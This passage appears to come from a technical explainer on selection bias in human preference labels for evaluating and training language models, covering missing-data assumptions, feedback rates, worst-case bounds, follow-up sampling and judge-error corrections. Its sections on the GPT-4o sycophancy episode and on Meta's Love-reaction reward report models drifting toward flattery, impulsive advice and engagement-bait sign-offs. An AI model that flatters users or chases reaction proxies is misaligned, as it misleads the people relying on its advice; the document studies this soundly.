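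A persona rating contains no information about an actual rater beyond the traits in the prompt. It can help the model learn faster how a 60-year-old graduate tends to rate a medical answer, but it can't show how the graduates who skipped that answer differ from those who rated it.

The method therefore still requires ratings to be missing at random (MAR) given the recorded traits and content. It also assumes that people with the same recorded traits judge the same content alike in both populations, which Guerdan and colleagues call "no concept drift". For example, a 60-year-old crowdworker and a 60-year-old patient must, on average, react to the medical answer in the same way. The method also needs overlap for raters as well as items.

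### Three tests with simulated dropout

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first is fully synthetic. The second uses 1,000 conversations from PRISM, a collection of people's chats with language models. GPT-5 simulated the human raters and scored helpfulness from 1 to 100. It could abstain, but it still had to give the rating it would have given, so the researchers knew the missing answers. The third uses 300 conversations from DICES, a safety dataset, each with 25 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

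In PRISM, the rated conversations came from users whom PRISM's researchers had steered toward controversial topics, while the target was ordinary conversation. In DICES, each rated conversation contained one type of harm, while the target conversations contained several. The experiments also varied the mix of raters, dropout and the quality of the persona ratings. The table shows the average error and the coverage of 95% intervals across these conditions.

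| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0.73, 6% | 1.30, 0% | 0.10, 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0.37, 0% | 10.00, 0% | 0.34, 0% |
| PPI++ | 0.69, 3% | 1.03, 0% | 0.06, 1% |
| RePPI | 0.10, 56% | 0.63, 66% | 0.04, 40% |
| Doubly robust, ω and π separate | 0.07, 85% | 0.68, 82% | 0.05, 32% |
| Doubly robust, combined weight | 0.03, 100% | 0.46, 93% | 0.02, 86% |

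RePPI is a version of PPI++ that first recalibrates the machine ratings against the human ones. Neither method adjusts for selection.

PPI++ had low coverage even though its estimates were close to the true values. On PRISM, it reduced a 10-point persona bias to about one point on a 100-point scale, but its intervals reached only half a point either side of the estimate, so they almost never contained the true value. Compared with PPI++, the doubly robust method roughly halved the error and widened the interval by two thirds. A team that needs only a rough rating might accept the PPI++ estimate, but not its interval.

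The doubly robust method also fails when covariate shift is too large or persona ratings correlate too weakly with human ratings. Its intervals stayed valid across the range of dropout rates, but only up to moderate covariate shift. In the test that varied persona quality on PRISM and DICES, the intervals were valid when persona and human ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65. Real persona ratings on DICES reached only 0.43 with GPT-5 and 0.23 with GPT-4o mini, although several models gave coverage comparable to that of artificial personas with a correlation of 0.6. The researchers measured shift as a distance between the two datasets after converting the text to 15 numbers, so the level of shift at which the method failed doesn't apply directly to other datasets.

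Two details make the results somewhat optimistic. Guerdan and colleagues chose a smaller network partly because it improved coverage, but a team can't measure coverage without knowing the true answer. In DICES, conversation content contributed much more to the measured shift than rater demographics did, so the experiment is weaker evidence about unrepresentative people than about unrepresentative items.

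A single check can be misleading. In the synthetic data, the simpler methods did better as dropout rose, because the raters who remained happened to give an average closer to the target. Two biases partly canceled, so reducing dropout would have made these methods' estimates worse.

### Who answers in practice

Guerdan and colleagues give annotators who opt out of highly sensitive content as an example of selection, but report no rate for it. The figures they do give count people who dropped out or were excluded, not how often annotators skipped particular items. In PRISM, 104 of 1,500 participants (6.9%) completed a background survey and then rated nothing. In DICES, the organizers excluded 19 of 123 raters (15.4%) for failing attention checks.

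Sensitive material can also drop out after people have answered. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues run a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models. They report in *compar:IA* (2026) that an automatic privacy filter removes about 5% of conversations, along with their votes, from the published data. If people reveal personal details mostly when they ask about health or work, the remaining votes underrepresent those topics.

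Volunteered feedback is much rarer than completed annotation. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of about 36,000 turns, and in 2% of conversations. Users of older public chatbots gave feedback more often. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users of Meta's largest version liked 4.0% of its messages and disliked about 3%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that users of BlenderBot 3's successor liked 2.6% of messages and disliked 2.2%, and that 31% of users gave feedback at least once.

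The balance of positive and negative feedback depends on the channel. BlenderBot's users clicked "like" more often than "dislike". But when Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect sentiment in the developers' next prompts, they found about seven negative turns for every positive one. Developers have to say what went wrong to get a better answer, but they don't have to say when an answer was good. The average feedback from either channel is therefore a poor measure of satisfaction, and the two channels need different corrections.

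Long conversations are also overrepresented. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that, in a large set of public chats, those containing written feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 overall. Part of the gap exists because a user can't comment on an answer before the second turn.

Feedback rates can be far higher when giving feedback is part of the job. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations (86.5%) in a small deployment of a clinical genomics tool. Unlike ordinary customers, the participants had agreed to a study procedure.

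### Why silence is hard to interpret

Suppose 1,000 answers receive 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. The feedback alone suggests 25% satisfaction. But the same counts would arise in both of these cases:

| Share satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 50% | 10 of 500 (2%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |

However many ratings are collected, they cannot by themselves show whether a high score reflects good answers or satisfied users being more likely to respond. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated thumbs feedback on a public dataset with known quality scores. Their models grouped conversations by topic and estimated satisfaction within each group. With only vague assumptions about response rates, every version missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage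 points. With more informative assumptions about how often users click, the error was 4 to 13 points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw feedback.

Besides the feedback itself, an operator needs to know how likely a satisfied user is to click. Morandi and Viswanathan say an operator can read the necessary facts from the feedback, which are how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. But both facts are the same in the two rows of the table.

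### Training on volunteered reactions

Some developers treat a lack of feedback as a negative label. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a Love reaction (a heart). Users do this for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers labeled those messages 1 and all others 0.

If only satisfied users react, the model learns

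(chance that the user is satisfied) × (chance that a satisfied user reacts).

If two messages each satisfy 80% of users, but one is a friendly goodbye that makes satisfied users twice as likely to react, the goodbye scores twice as high. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem with copying text. Users copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoy it.

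Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. They then trained chatbots with different weights on a reward for hearts and tested them on live users. With the highest weight, Love reactions rose by 28%, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by about half. The helpfulness score dropped by 16%. The reward model also penalized some appropriate refusals, since people rarely give refusals a heart.

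The live test assigned users to chatbots at random, so the new training caused the extra hearts. But users chose whether to react, so the increase could reflect more satisfaction, more willingness to click, or both. Across ten chatbot versions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts, but this shows only that it predicted clicks well. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return the following week, which is some evidence that clicks track satisfaction.

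### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The company believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been restraining sycophancy.

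Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead.

The published account of the episode contains little evidence of selection, although people often cite it as a failure of unrepresentative feedback. It doesn't include what share of users clicked, who they were, or whether the others felt differently. The company's trial metrics normally include side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Usage patterns don't depend on users volunteering opinions, so the favorable results suggest that many users liked the model at the time.

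The evidence better fits the explanation that the labels measured a different preference from the intended one. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Someone can enjoy flattery today and regret the advice next month. If the human labels record today's reaction, a correction based on a perfectly random sample of users will still estimate only that reaction, though without bias. Selection may have made the problem worse, but removing it would not have been enough. OpenAI's account also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because the update combined several changes.

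A team could distinguish selection from changing preferences by asking a random sample of users to rate an answer immediately and again a few weeks later. If almost everyone responds, a gap between the volunteered ratings and the sample's immediate ratings is due to selection. A gap between the sample's immediate and later ratings means preferences changed.

### Voters on public comparison sites

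*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that votes on Chatbot Arena reflect two decisions, to use the site and then to vote. The site reveals the models' names after a vote, which gives people who are curious about the models a reason to vote. compar:IA works the same way, and its voters are unpaid. By February 2026, it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. The ratio of votes to prompts isn't a response rate, because one vote can cover a conversation with several prompts. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and Termignon and colleagues warn that self-selection affects its rankings.

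The people who vote also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Besides picking a winner or declaring a tie, voters can say that both answers are bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models.

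New voters explain some of this. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. But individual voters also became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month. The researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people, and the monthly change within voters was measured only for those who kept coming back.

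This conflicts with the assumption that people with the same traits judge alike in both populations. Even the same voters would give different verdicts in 2023 and 2024. But the problem mostly affects absolute judgments. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Old labels are therefore safer for estimating which of two answers people prefer than how many people find an answer acceptable.

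For absolute judgments, a team can keep showing people some of the same pairs. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in harshness from other models' pairs and subtracted it. This cut the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Rules for collecting labels

Comparisons are best assigned to annotators at random. If annotators choose from a list instead, the team can't tell whether coding comparisons get different labels because of the code or because of the people who chose them. Under random assignment, every comparison goes to a similar mix of people. If 40% of annotators skip one comparison and only about 5% skip each of most others, the likely cause is something about that comparison. Random assignment doesn't correct for who joined the annotator pool.

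**Teams should offer annotators a "cannot judge" answer and keep those answers in the data.** Without that option, people who can't decide either click at random or leave. The team should ask for a reason, since "I don't know this subject" and "these are equally good" need different treatment. It can also ask for a best guess, as Guerdan and colleagues did with GPT-5, unless the annotator finds the content distressing. Reports should include the number of "cannot judge" answers. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), two annotators coded 80 deliberately difficult responses and could mark a field as unclassifiable. On one field they agreed in 54 of 64 cases, after the researchers merged categories and excluded abstentions. Readers can see from the denominator that this 84% agreement rate leaves out a fifth of the responses.

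**Pay should not depend on whether annotators skip.** At 20 pence per answer, a comparison that takes 30 seconds pays £24 an hour, while one that takes two minutes pays £6. Annotators then have a good reason to skip the hard comparisons, where the judge is most often wrong. Paying for time, or paying the same for "cannot judge" as for a preference, makes skipping less attractive. The team still has to watch for people who click "cannot judge" within seconds.

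Annotation projects should log every comparison shown, recording the annotator, time, response order and outcome, including timeouts, closed windows and failed attention checks. If labels are missing at random (MAR), an analyst could calculate the combined weight without the skipped assignments by comparing the completed ones directly with the target population. But only the log shows how much is missing and whether skipping is concentrated in certain topics or people. It also identifies whom to follow up with.

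Logging has drawbacks on public sites. compar:IA requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, which protects privacy and encourages participation but also means that nobody can weight its votes by age or occupation. A site could keep this arrangement for most visitors and invite a small random sample to answer a few background questions. If the site records each visitor's probability of being invited, the only unknown selection left in that sample is who declines.

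## What can be done when selection depends on the missing judgments themselves?

When people leave comparisons unanswered because of what they would have said, a team cannot determine the true win rate from the recorded data alone. It can report every win rate that fits the data, collect some of the missing answers, or use outside knowledge of how the labels went missing.

Suppose a team draws 1,000 comparisons at random from its pool and sends them to annotators, who answer 700 and skip 300. Of the 700 answers, 392 (56%) favor the new model over the old one.

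### Two populations with the same data

Both of these populations would produce exactly those records:

| | Answered (700) | Skipped (300) | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 392 favor the new model (56%) | 168 would favor it (56%) | 56% |
| Population 2 | 392 favor the new model (56%) | 90 would favor it (30%) | 48.2% |

In population 1, annotators answer 70% of the time whichever model they prefer, so the labels are missing completely at random. In population 2, they answer 81% of the time when they prefer the new model and 59% when they prefer the old one, so the labels are missing not at random (MNAR). Preferences differ between the two populations, but the team sees the same 700 answers and 300 gaps in both, so no statistical test can distinguish them.

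Recorded features don't help, because the same two possibilities exist within every topic, length and language. The AI judge's verdicts don't help either, because the team knows how the judge voted on the 300 skipped comparisons but not how often it was wrong on them.

There is a partial exception when people supply more than one kind of label. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), a team can test a strict version of missing at random (MAR) if at least two variables have gaps. For example, annotators might give each comparison a preference and a safety rating, and skip either one. If the safety ratings are worse where the preference is missing, after accounting for recorded features, the strict version is false, but finding no such difference doesn't prove it true.

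A more capable AI judge would face the same ambiguity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that AI with the current architecture will not do better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data. That forecast could be wrong, since a strong model may know a lot about why people skip items, but that knowledge would have to come from outside these records.

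### Worst-case bounds

The team can calculate the lowest and highest win rates that fit its data. If all 300 skipped comparisons would have gone to the old model, the new model's win rate is 0.7 × 56% = 39.2%. If all would have gone to the new model, it is 39.2% + 30% = 69.2%. The bounds are 30 points apart because 30% of the comparisons have no answer.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this analysis to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had already used such bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too wide.

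Sampling error widens the range. Each bound has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so allowing for two standard errors at each end gives a range of roughly 36% to 72%. Drawing more comparisons would reduce the sampling error, but the 30-point gap between the bounds would remain as long as annotators skip 30% of the comparisons they receive. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't narrow this gap either, because changing the 300 missing labels from all zeros to all ones moves the average judge error, and therefore the corrected win rate, by 30 points.

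The bounds are nearly useless for volunteered feedback. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 1% to 97%.

Narrower ranges require assumptions, and stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. Manski (2003) calls this tradeoff the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. MAR is strong enough to reduce the range to a single number, and the data can't refute it.

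Filling in missing answers can hide such an assumption. In multiple imputation, an analyst uses a model to draw several plausible values for each missing answer, then combines the results. *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) criticizes analysts for usually saying little about whether the assumption behind those values is credible. A model trained on the 700 answers will tend to impute preferences like those of the people who answered. The spread between imputations then reflects uncertainty under MAR, but not the chance that MAR is false.

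### How different could the skipped comparisons be?

A sensitivity analysis is a compromise between assuming the worst case and assuming that judgments are missing at random (MAR). The team sets a limit on how far the win rate on skipped comparisons may differ from the 56% on answered ones. Each percentage point of difference moves the overall win rate by 0.3 percentage points.

| Largest allowed difference | Possible win rates |
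|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| 5 points | 54.5% to 57.5% |
| 10 points | 53% to 59% |
| 20 points | 50% to 62% |
| No limit | 39.2% to 69.2% |

The new model loses its majority only if people would favor it on fewer than 36% of the skipped comparisons. Readers can debate whether a 20-point gap is plausible more easily than whether the labels are missing at random.

The team can also assume a limit on how much the odds of answering differ between people who prefer the new model and the rest. In population 2, those odds are 81 to 19 and 59 to 41, a ratio of about three. If the team believes that neither group's odds are more than twice the other's, the win rate lies between 50.9% and 60.7%. If the limit is raised to about 2.3, the range reaches 50%, and the team can no longer conclude that a majority prefers the new model.

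The team can't get the limit from the data, but an earlier project in which annotators eventually judged every example would be a reasonable source if the task and annotators were similar. The team should choose the limit before seeing which values preserve its conclusion.

### Following up a random sample

The most reliable remedy is to get some of the missing answers. Suppose the team picks 60 of the 300 skipped comparisons at random, persuades the annotators to answer all 60, and finds that 24 (40%) favor the new model. Each of these answers stands for five skipped comparisons, so the estimated win rate is

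0.7 × 56% + 0.3 × 40% = 51.2%.

Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* that the method comes from Hansen and Hurwitz (1946), who proposed mailing a questionnaire to everyone in a sample and then sending interviewers to a random selection of those who hadn't replied. The combined estimate is unbiased whatever the reasons for not replying, because the researchers choose at random which of the missing answers to collect.

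The variance has two parts. The first is the variance the team would have with all 1,000 answers. The second comes from following up only 60 of the 300:

0.512 × 0.488 / 1,000 + 0.3² × (0.4 × 0.6 / 60) × (1 − 60/300).

The square root gives a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with 1.6 if the team had followed up all 300. Even 30 follow-ups would give an estimate with a standard error of 3.0 points, which is far more useful than a 30-point range.

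The same weights fix the correction for the judge's error. Suppose the judge favors the new model on 60% of the pool, 60% of the answered comparisons, and 60% of the skipped ones. It then overstates the new model's win rate by 4 points where people answered and 20 points where they didn't. PPI based on the 700 answers subtracts 4 points and gives 56%. Subtracting the weighted error of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8 points gives 51.2%.

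Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up sample responds, which Neusy and colleagues call unrealistic today. If only 40 of the 60 answer and 16 of them favor the new model, the usual adjustment gives those 40 more weight, and the estimate is again 51.2%. This assumes that the 20 who didn't answer would have favored the new model at the same rate as the 40 who did. Without that assumption, the win rate lies between 47.2% and 57.2%, before sampling error. The follow-up still reduces the range from 30 points to 10.

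With a fixed budget, a team should choose a small sample and follow up persistently on missing responses. Neusy and colleagues simulated telephone follow-up using data from real business surveys. They derived the smallest sample size that would use up the budget on average with no limit on calls per business. This size maximized the expected response rate, and in the simulations it also came close to minimizing bias and mean squared error. They assumed that a business was equally likely to respond on every call, an assumption that may not hold for annotators who have already refused twice.

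Statistical agencies use this design. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024) report in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* that the Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample in two rounds.

For preference labels, the follow-up should normally go to the person who skipped the comparison. A specialist can say which answer is technically better, but the original annotator might have preferred the other one. The team should also accept "equally good" as an answer, so that annotators with no preference don't click at random.

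### When labeling depends only on the human preference

One kind of MNAR can be corrected without new labels. In this kind, the chance that an example is labeled depends on which response people prefer and on nothing else related to the judge's verdict. The correction uses the judge's two agreement rates from the first section, q₁ where people prefer A (sensitivity) and q₀ where they prefer B (specificity).

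Among comparisons where people prefer A, the labeled ones are effectively a random sample, so the gold subset gives the right sensitivity. It gives the right specificity for the same reason, because the labeled comparisons where people prefer B are also effectively a random sample. Selection changes how many comparisons of each kind are in the gold subset, but not the judge's accuracy within each kind.

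Solving the first section's formula for the judge's average, θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), for the true win rate θ gives

θ = (judge's average + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and picks A in 60% of the pool. The true win rate is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 57.1%. Now suppose comparisons are three times as likely to get a label when people prefer A, so that A wins 80% of the gold subset. The judge picks A on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of that subset, so it appears to understate A's win rate by 4 points. PPI adds those 4 points to the judge's 60% and gives 64%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 57.1%.

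The tuned version, PPI++, does even worse here. It sets λ to about 0.61 to minimize the variance, which gives a win rate of about 70%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimate has the same form as PPI++ but removes the bias by setting λ to 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), or 1.43 in this case.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated this kind of selection. The true share of positive labels stayed at 50%, while their share in the human-labeled gold subset ranged from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but PPI did not. The simulation held the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show that they stay fixed for real judges.

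### What the Rogan-Gladen correction costs

Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies errors in the numerator. This divisor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores the human preference. For a very large pool, with m₁ gold comparisons where people prefer A and m₀ where they prefer B, the variance is about

[θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / J².

With 1,000 randomly chosen human labels and the judge above, the standard error is 1.6 points for Rogan-Gladen, 1.2 for PPI and 1.1 for PPI++. The human labels alone also give 1.6, so under random labeling this judge doesn't make the Rogan-Gladen estimate more precise than using the labels alone.

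*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples with random labeling, PPI is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and that the two are equally precise only if the judge is perfect. The researchers also compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 41 to 49 human labels per pair. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

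These results are consistent with the simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ are both valid under random labeling, and PPI++ is more precise, but only Rogan-Gladen is valid when selection depends on the human label. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* leaves changes in the share of positive labels to future work.

The larger risk is using Rogan-Gladen when its assumption is false. In the running example from earlier sections, where 80% of the gold subset is hard, labeling depends on difficulty. If the judge wrongly picks A on 34% of hard comparisons and wrongly picks B on 12%, while the figures for easy ones are 4% and 2%, the methods give these results:

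| What labeling depends on | True win rate | Human labels alone | PPI | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human preference | 57.1% | 80% | 64% | 57.1% |
| Difficulty | 54% | 54% | 42% | −4% |

A negative win rate is at least a sign that something is wrong, although a small gold subset can produce one by chance. A milder violation would produce a plausible but wrong win rate. Annotators who skip close calls are a likely source of such violations, because judges also tend to make more mistakes on those.

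Sensitivity and specificity can also vary with the model that wrote the responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology benchmark questions, where Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

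The paper recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. This is a useful warning, but an interval that includes zero does not guarantee that a shared correction is accurate. In mathematics, the models were nearly tied and the intervals included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

Researchers already use the correction on large datasets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs with reference labels. The researchers then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs and listed the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. With a J of 0.84, modest changes in those rates would matter less than they did for the biology questions.

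*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) suggests collecting a second labeled sample from the target data and checking which properties stayed the same. If sensitivity and specificity match but the share of positive labels doesn't, Rogan-Gladen is the natural choice. If people agree with each judge verdict equally often in both samples, the team can apply those agreement rates to the judge's verdicts instead. Random labels already give a valid PPI estimate for the pool that supplied the second sample, so the check is mainly useful for later pools built in a similar way.

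### Changing who answers, but not what they think

A team can also learn about missing answers by randomizing an instrument, which is something that affects whether people respond but not what they prefer. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) gives the example of HIV surveys in Zambia. Some interviewers were better at persuading people to take a test, but the choice of interviewer is unlikely to affect whether someone has HIV.

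For annotation, the instrument could be pay. Suppose the team had offered standard pay for a random half of its 1,000 comparisons and a bonus for the other half:

| | Sent | Answered | Favor the new model | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pay | 500 | 300 (60%) | 174 (58%) | 34.8% to 74.8% |
| Bonus | 500 | 400 (80%) | 218 (54.5%) | 43.6% to 63.6% |

Randomization makes the true win rate the same in both halves, apart from chance. The true rate must therefore lie within both sets of bounds, which leaves 43.6% to 63.6%. The drop from 58% to 54.5% suggests that answering depends on preference, but the evidence is weak because the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about nine times as many comparisons.

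If the bonus never discourages anyone from answering, the team can also work out what the additional respondents think. They are 20% of the group and add 43.6 − 34.8 = 8.8 points to the share favoring the new model, so 44% of them favor it. If the same proportion of the 20% who still don't answer favor it, which the experiment gives no reason to believe, the true win rate is 43.6 + 8.8 = 52.4%.

A Norwegian survey shows that such a step can fail badly. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey that asked a random sample of adults about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Each person was randomly assigned a chance, from 0% to 10%, of winning a $110 payment card for taking part. Participation rose from 45.7% with no incentive to about 51.6% with the largest incentives. Because government records covered everyone, the researchers could compare participants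 with the whole population.

Raising participation with incentives made the estimates worse. Before the lockdown, participants offered no incentive had earned 18% more than the population, and those offered a high incentive had earned 30% more. The people attracted by the incentive differed more from nonparticipants than those who took part without one. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling often increased the bias. Worst-case bounds contained the true value but were wide, and some methods with seemingly mild assumptions were far off.

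Dutz and colleagues found two kinds of nonparticipants. Some saw the invitation but declined because the incentive was too low, while others never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, so incentives and reminders changed the mix of participants in opposite ways. A model that separated the groups produced estimates closer to the truth. A team could make the same distinction by logging every comparison shown to annotators.

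The incentives in Norway didn't appear to change people's answers, which is a condition for using them as an instrument. But a bonus might make annotators read more carefully, which could change their preferences. A bonus for accepting a task is less likely to do this than one that depends on the quality of the answer.

An instrument must also change the response rate enough to be useful. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes an election survey that randomized an advance postcard, the study's title, the question order and whether a prepaid incentive was visible. Together, these had no clear effect on who responded (p = 0.418), so the researchers didn't use them as instruments.

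Callback data, which record how many contacts each person needed before answering, can be used to estimate the missing judgments. Suppose 1,000 annotators are asked which model they prefer. Of the 500 who answer the first request, 57.4% favor the new model, as do 52.5% of the 200 who answer after a reminder. If preference changes the odds of answering by the same factor at both requests, about 40% of the remaining 300 would favor the new model. But if three of the late votes for the new model had gone against it, the estimate would be 36%. The Norwegian results are also a reason for caution, since a trend across reminders can differ from a trend across incentives.

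### When experts decide which labels exist

Sometimes an expert's decision causes labels to be missing. When a judge denies bail, no one can observe whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this "selective labels" problem is especially hard because the expert is predicting the same outcome the model is supposed to learn. Overlap also fails because some defendants are legally ineligible for release.

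The equivalent for preference data is a reviewer who decides which comparisons to send to annotators, or which responses users may see. If the reviewer drops every comparison whose winner seems obvious, the gold subset contains no evidence about whether the AI judge gets those comparisons right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' consistency to fill in missing labels. If experts almost always withhold a certain kind of case, the method treats their prediction as the true label. It can then weight the remaining labeled cases in the usual way, which still assumes MAR. They tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The county learns whether a child was later placed outside the home only for the reports it investigates.

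Adding the experts' predictions barely changed measured performance on the real data, because staff rarely rejected any type of report consistently. It helped on partly simulated data, where the consistently rejected cases were designed to be low-risk. The method therefore works if the experts are right, but if they share a misconception, it adds that misconception to the labels.

Earlier work on selective labels used disagreement between experts instead, and a team can set this up by assigning comparisons to reviewers at random. Suppose three reviewers each handle a third of the 1,000 comparisons and send 90%, 70% and 50% of them to annotators. Only 10% of the most lenient reviewer's comparisons then lack a human label. If 54% of the labels on the other 90% favor the new model, the worst-case bounds on its win rate across all of that reviewer's comparisons are 48.6% and 58.6%. Because the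 reviewer's comparisons were assigned at random, the same bounds apply to the whole pool, apart from sampling error.

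## Does correcting for selection improve the trained model?

Correcting for selection can make a win rate or a training loss unbiased without making the trained model better. It helps most when the model is too simple to represent people's preferences, or when the loss also includes an AI judge's labels. For neural networks trained on human labels alone, the evidence is mixed, and in some experiments the correction made the model slightly worse.

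Correcting for selection can remove bias without improving the trained model, because unbiasedness describes an average over many repetitions, while a developer trains and releases one model. Weights that remove bias usually add noise. The confidence interval around a reported win rate shows this noise, but in training, the policy (the language model that writes the responses) learns from it.

### When a model can ignore selection

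Suppose training uses only human labels, and labeling depends only on recorded features. Among comparisons with the same features, let P be the share on which people prefer A, π the labeling probability, and p the model's prediction. These comparisons contribute to the expected loss in proportion to

π × [−P log p − (1 − P) log(1 − p)].

The bracketed expression is lowest at p = P for any π, so selection changes how much each kind of comparison counts, but not the best prediction for it. If a Bradley-Terry model can match P for every kind of comparison at once, the same scores minimize the loss under any labeling rule that covers enough comparisons to determine them. The usual unweighted maximum likelihood fit then needs no correction, and in large samples weighting can only make it less precise.

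A misspecified model can't match P everywhere. Fitting it trades accuracy on some comparisons for accuracy on others, and that trade-off depends on which comparisons have labels. Suppose a pool of comparisons is 80% chat and 20% coding. People prefer the longer response in 70% of chat comparisons and 30% of coding comparisons. A team sends mostly coding comparisons to annotators, so coding makes up 80% of the labels. The table shows each fitted model's predicted probability that people prefer the longer response.

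| Reward model | Labels match the pool | 80% coding labels | 80% coding labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One length preference for everything | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| Separate preferences for chat and coding | 70% chat, 30% coding | 70% chat, 30% coding | 70% chat, 30% coding |

When the labels are mostly about coding, the simple model learns to favor short responses. A policy that always gave the shorter response would match people's preference in 38% of comparisons. With weighting, the policy would give the longer response instead and match in 62%. The richer model, which includes the feature the simple model lacks, matches in 70% with or without weights, so adding the feature helps more than weighting does.

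The Bradley-Terry model can itself be misspecified, however large the network that produces the scores. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If annotators label only the A–B and B–C pairs, the fitted scores imply that A beats C 84% of the time, but people prefer A to C only 30% of the time. If Bradley-Terry were correct, the model would have predicted the A–C result without any labels on that pair.

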